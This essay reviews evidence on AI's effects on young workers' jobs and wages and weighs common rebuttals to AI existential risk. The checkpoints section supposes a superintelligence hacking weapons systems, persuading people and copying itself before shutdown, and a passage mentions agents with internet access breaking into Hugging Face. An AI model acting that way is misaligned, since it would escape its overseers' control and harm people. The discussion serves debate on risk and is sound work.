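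*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two Google economists, attributes the fall in job vacancies to interest rates rather than AI. Using more than 238 million job advertisements, it finds that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and exposed occupations are common in industries that are sensitive to borrowing costs, such as finance and technology. If AI were replacing beginners, advertisements for junior jobs should also have fallen more steeply than those for senior jobs, but the two fell roughly in parallel.

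A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, it loses a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups hardly shrink, because younger colleagues age into them.

Google sells AI, so its economists have a reason to welcome this conclusion, but their point about timing is good. Companies could hardly have reorganised around ChatGPT by the middle of 2023, when almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. The later decline is harder to blame on interest rates, because the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued in *Canaries, Interest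 Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring poorly. Both explanations could be partly right, with interest rates behind more of the early decline and AI behind more of the recent one.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

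| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. Demand for young graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so AI may affect employment by reducing demand for graduates. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

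### Why other studies find less

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption in the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should work in the jobs most at risk. The Lab's first analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its latest analysis, from 2026, again found only a modest effect on employment and no jump in how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

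This is consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers lowers total employment by about 1% at most (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19), which could easily go unnoticed in national figures. The 19% is therefore not evidence of mass job loss.

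Findings on new graduates also depend on what researchers measure. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that the graduates most exposed to AI started out with five percentage points lower employment and 13% lower earnings, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in the second study but lowers average earnings in the first. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at graduates as a whole, which would dilute losses in the most exposed subjects.

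Evidence from France resembles the American payroll data. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But total employment at companies that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere, partly because fewer people are leaving their jobs.

There is less evidence on wages, and it is less consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. It puts the lost wages at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but not in base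 pay.

The Apollo result would fit the wage ceiling well, but some of the slowdown in pay growth may be a return to normal. Low earners had the largest losses and top earners had none, and pay for low earners had risen unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, when employers struggled to fill vacancies.

Together, the studies support the claim that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. They give reasonable but disputed evidence that AI has made some careers harder to enter. None tests what happens when AI can do a whole job cheaply.

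### Losing influence along with work

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebelling. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence, because they can strike, refuse to fight or take their money elsewhere.
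2. AI gradually takes over both the physical and the mental work, so institutions need people less.
3. Each company and government does what benefits it at the time, which increasingly means relying on AI and paying less attention to people.
4. By the time people object, they no longer have enough influence to reverse the change.

The argument doesn't need premise 2, because no step requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows a similar scenario to the point where people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

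"Jobs will not vanish" isn't a complete answer, because workers' influence depends on what an employer loses when one of them leaves. A carer who earns $20 because the AI alternative costs $20 can still cause some trouble by going on strike. If the alternative costs 4 cents, the carer earns 4 cents and the employer will hardly notice a strike. Full employment at such wages would leave workers with almost no bargaining power.

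Oil-funded states give the argument some historical support, since several of them depend little on taxing their citizens' work and give those citizens little say in government. But Norway is both rich in oil and democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that losing economic leverage is most dangerous where people's political rights are already weak. In one respect, the United States would face a bigger change than Norway did, because most of its government's revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages.

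Pensioners are an even better counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, but politicians in democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Governments also support people with severe disabilities, which is hard to explain if they help only those whose labour they need. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among relatives who work, and that officials and soldiers who might refuse unjust orders help to protect pensioners' votes. AI could replace those officials and soldiers too. This reply narrows the argument from jobs in general to a few especially important ones, such as those in the police, army and courts. A country could keep people in those jobs by law, even if AI did them more cheaply.

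*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption does need a defence. AI companies depend on investors, customers and permission to build data centres, and if millions of people lost their incomes, they would buy less and might well vote to stop AI development. This check works only if people use it while they still have money and votes that count, so the speed of the change matters a great deal. Sudden mass layoffs would probably provoke a response, but a slow decline in hiring might never do so.

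Gradual disempowerment is a reason to care about labour markets, but it is more speculative than the economics it starts from. The wage ceiling follows from a few stated assumptions, while the step from low wages to a permanent loss of political influence depends on how institutions would behave in conditions no country has experienced.

### Wages, labour's share and the next recession

The unemployment rate is a poor test of whether human work is losing its value, because people can accept lower pay or stop looking for jobs. Wages in occupations highly exposed to AI are a better test, if researchers compare people of similar age and education. Iscenko and Curto Millet also recommend tracking wages alongside employment, vacancies and changes in the tasks within each job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) could give researchers a common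 set of occupations to compare.

Labour's share of national income would show whether wages are keeping up with the wealth AI creates. The share can fall even when wages rise. In the earlier example, it fell from 60% to 20% while total wages more than tripled. If the share fell while real wages rose, workers would be getting richer, but more slowly than owners. A fall in both the share and real wages in exposed occupations, lasting several years, would be strong evidence against the rebuttal.

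*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, which could reveal layoffs quickly. But new graduates usually can't claim this insurance because they haven't worked long enough. The tracker would therefore miss much of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, and low numbers from it wouldn't show that people looking for their first job are unaffected.

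The next recession will test Briggs's theory that companies wait for a downturn to automate. If employment in occupations exposed to AI fell no further than elsewhere and recovered just as fast, that would support the rebuttal much more strongly than employment during the current expansion does. If companies laid off many people in those occupations and then used AI instead of rehiring when sales recovered, the low unemployment of 2026 would have been weak evidence that jobs will not vanish.

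A more direct test of the hidden assumption is to compare what employers pay for the same finished work from a person and from an AI, including the cost of checking it. If people still did much of that work at good wages after AI had become cheaper and just as reliable, customers' preference for people would be stronger than the horse comparison suggests.

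## "Other dangers are more urgent" and "AI is not a threat yet"

Someone can accept all four premises of the loss-of-control argument and still oppose acting on it this year. A health minister might believe that AI could one day destroy humanity but prefer to spend the next $100 million on malaria, or prefer to wait because they expect engineers to know far better in ten years what to guard against. About half of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement gave a reason of this kind. More evidence that the danger is real won't persuade them unless it also shows that acting now would do more good than acting later or working on something else.

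### Size, probability and the value of extra effort

"More urgent" can mean that a danger would do more harm, that it is more likely, or that extra money would achieve more against it. Three hypothetical dangers show how their ranking can depend on which meaning is used.

| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $100 million removes | Deaths prevented |
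|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global disaster | 1 billion | 0.2% | 2 million | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Regional war | 20 million | 5% | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 |
| Existing disease | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

The global disaster would kill the most people and the disease is the most likely, but the money would save the most lives if spent on preventing the war. Only the last column shows where a donor should give the first $100 million. If a second $100 million would remove only another 0.5% of the risk of war, it would prevent about 5,000 deaths, compared with 10,000 if spent on preventing the global disaster. The donor should then support both, just as governments fund both fire brigades and flood defences.

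Experts' estimates of AI dangers also show that the more likely danger isn't always the one that precautions would reduce most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts thought concentration of power was slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 than reckless competition between developers (18.0% against 16.6%). But they expected practical precautions to lower the first figure by about 7 percentage points and the second by about 10. A "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far milder than extinction. The experts also didn't estimate what the precautions would cost, so their answers can't show where money would do the most good.

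Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does include cost. In this economist's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of a life.

Jones cautiously suggests an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Jones puts the risk at 1%, and American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of national income to reduce the risk.

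In Jones's full model, the optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of national income if the risk is 1% and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. With the same assumptions, the equation gives optimal spending of zero once the risk falls below about 0.24%. These results depend heavily on guesses about how effective the spending would be, such as the guess that it could remove at most half of the risk.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares catastrophe arguments to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Jones's model avoids this problem because it counts only people alive today and puts a finite value on their lives. But it compares spending on AI safety with ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays, so it doesn't answer someone who would rather spend the money on climate change. For that,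 researchers would have to make the same calculation for other dangers, which Jones's method allows.

Richards and colleagues also point out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing it. The example partly supports them, but this small amount of spending has achieved a lot. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Richards and colleagues also favour some research on existential risk from AI, and deny only that this risk belongs beside nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority.

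The claim that other dangers are more urgent would be well supported if independent estimates regularly found that another $100 million prevents several times as many deaths when spent on, say, pandemic preparedness as when spent on reducing AI risk. At present, nobody has a reliable estimate of what the money would achieve against AI risk.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

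Many critics think that warnings of extinction draw attention and money away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI.
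2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts people from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes, the opposite of what the argument would predict. Worry about one danger of AI can also lead people to look harder at others. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

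Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Readers can judge the paper's logic because it states every premise. His affiliation matters more where the conclusion depends on the choice of examples. California did pass a law on the most powerful models, SB 53, a year after the veto.

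Critics can make a better case than this reconstruction gives them. They need only one of the four effects. Growing attention to present harms doesn't refute them, because it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Richards and colleagues explain that such talk could slow it because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Rules written for superintelligence may also suit present problems badly. For example, restricting open-weight models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

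Richards and colleagues are less convincing when they add that attention to present harms can't get in the way of work on existential risk. If attention is limited, focusing on either one can draw attention away from the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim on the public. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either no headlines or five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the same style so that only the subject would differ between the sets. In the first experiment, participants mainly rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and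 how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all of these.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and may have risen slightly. People consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

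The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair summary of how a few headlines affect public concern, but critics mostly worry about budgets, laws and researchers' time. Even if people rate every danger nine out of ten, a parliament can't debate every bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the study doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

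American state laws are a more direct test of whether regulators lost interest. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that states passed 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Of the 2025 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, in the same year that California's and New York's laws on frontier models attracted so much attention. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had passed another 109 by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025. The Trump administration's effort to limit state AI laws of every kind is a likelier cause of that drop than talk of extinction. Chatbots were the busiest subject of 2026, with close to 100 bills in 34 states, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

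Critics can point to at least one clear case of narrowing focus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Its stated aim is to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Whether present harms get less attention as a result will depend on how much influence those other assessments have.

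The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For instance, disinformation that makes governments distrust each other would make it harder for them to agree on how to handle a pandemic or a dangerous AI.

The distraction claim would have strong support if funding or legislation to address present harms fell as existential risk gained attention, and fell most at the foundations and parliaments that had taken up existential risk. A general fall would be weaker evidence. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests more ordinary reasons why little effort goes into addressing harms such as AI addiction and the loss of skills: regulations don't cover them, companies have little financial incentive to prevent them, and they are hard to identify.

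### "People are the danger, not AI"

Another common reply is that human carelessness, greed and malice are the real problem. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and their version runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
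4. There is therefore little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over.

They object mainly to the last step, because finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. They also suspect the first premise is empty. If every accident with a technology counts as a human failing because somebody chose to build or use it, the premise is also true of bridges and aspirin, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI. Human failings may also be too hard to fix in time.

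Critics can answer that measures against carelessness work whichever forecast about AI is right. OpenAI's July incident supports this answer, because better procedures for handling alerts might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and writing those procedures would not have required a theory of superintelligence. But the staff did need to know what a group of agents could do with internet access, which researchers learn by studying AI.

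The slogan is literally true of misuse, but that is where it helps least. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If AI gives those skills to ten million people, the expected number rises to 1, so the danger grows a thousandfold even though people are no more malicious than before.

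Investigations of serious AI incidents could show how far the argument holds. If ordinary measures such as answering alerts and protecting passwords would have prevented nearly all of them, it would make sense to spend most of the money on those measures. Incidents in which competent staff followed good procedures and still lost control of an agent would be evidence against the argument.

### When preparation has to start

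"Not yet" reasonably describes the danger from today's systems. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a blog post by an AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real" but argues that it is far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, was more dismissive and compared the worry to fearing "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

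Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied to Ng in 2019 that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger will arrive:

latest start = date of the danger − time needed to prepare.

If safeguards take eight years to develop and the danger is ten years away, people must begin within two years. If the danger may come in five years, they are already three years late, but they should still start because unfinished safeguards may give some protection. The forecasts of human-level AI mentioned earlier range from about 2030 to 2040. If the danger came when human-level AI did, the work should have begun in 2022 for the early date but could wait until 2032 for the late one.

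Planning for the average date can mean starting too late. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the danger comes in eight years and a 75% chance that it comes in 20. The average is 17 years. An eight-year project timed to finish by then would start in nine years, and there is a 25% chance that the danger would come before it started.

Computer security has a formal version of this rule for quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. As *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) explains, an organisation must act when

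X + Y > Z,

where X is how many years its data must stay secret, Y is how many years it needs to change its systems, and Z is how many years remain until such a computer exists. X matters because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs seven years to switch should start if the computer may arrive within 32 years. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) notes that several governments have set binding deadlines on this reasoning, before anyone has demonstrated such a machine.

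Preparing for AI is harder than replacing encryption. Engineers already have the new encryption and can estimate how long it will take to install. Nobody knows what a complete set of safeguards for superhuman AI would look like, so the eight years in the example could just as well be three or thirty.

That uncertainty is also the best argument for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The European Union experienced a mild form of the first problem. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them later.

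Waiting can be the better choice even when a safeguard takes eight years to prepare. Suppose the danger certainly won't arrive within eight years, and a government that acts now has a 50% chance of choosing the right safeguard. If it waits two years, it will know more and have a 90% chance, but the safeguard will be ready in time only if the danger doesn't arrive within ten years. Waiting is better if there is more than about a 56% chance that it won't (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

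This calculation assumes that the government can't do anything useful in the meantime, which is rarely true. It can pay for research, train inspectors and require companies to report incidents, and it can easily change or drop any of these later. Someone also has to do the work that produces the better knowledge people are waiting for. Waiting therefore makes much more sense for permanent bans and detailed technical rules than for research.

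Records of how long companies take to fix safety problems would help settle whether "not yet" is a reason to wait. Companies could safely start later if they usually needed only months to reliably fix a newly discovered problem. But if fixes took years, or kept failing as models improved, companies would need to start now even if forecasts put the danger far in the future.

### Later chances to intervene

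Some people are happy to wait because they expect clear warnings. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument, a superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only if people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against the first of these mistakes when he said of a doomsday computer, "don't build one". On this view, people can prevent the catastrophe because each mistake is an opportunity to intervene.

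Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence existed, it could break into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise in advance that a system was dangerous and agree not to build it. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

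Critics have a good answer to the first objection, that people couldn't stop a superintelligence because it is by definition better than them at nearly everything. Real systems may become dangerous well before they reach that level, while they still make mistakes and depend on people, and the checkpoints would be far more useful against such systems. Anthropic's six-week training delay also shows that a leading company will sometimes stop.

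A harder problem is that people may not intervene even when they can. Richards and colleagues treat the checkpoints as signs that the risk deserves more attention. But a warning helps only if it comes early enough. If the economy became fully automated three years before the danger arrived, and safeguards took eight years to put in place, they would be five years late even if people started on them the same day.

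People who rely on later warnings could make their claim testable by naming the warning signs now and saying what should happen when each one appears. Anthropic's safety thresholds, such as its early warning for automated research, are a partial example. There would be good reason to trust later checkpoints if AI companies responded to such warnings with stricter safeguards or a pause, even when they lost customers as a result, but little reason if they kept redefining the thresholds as their models reached them.
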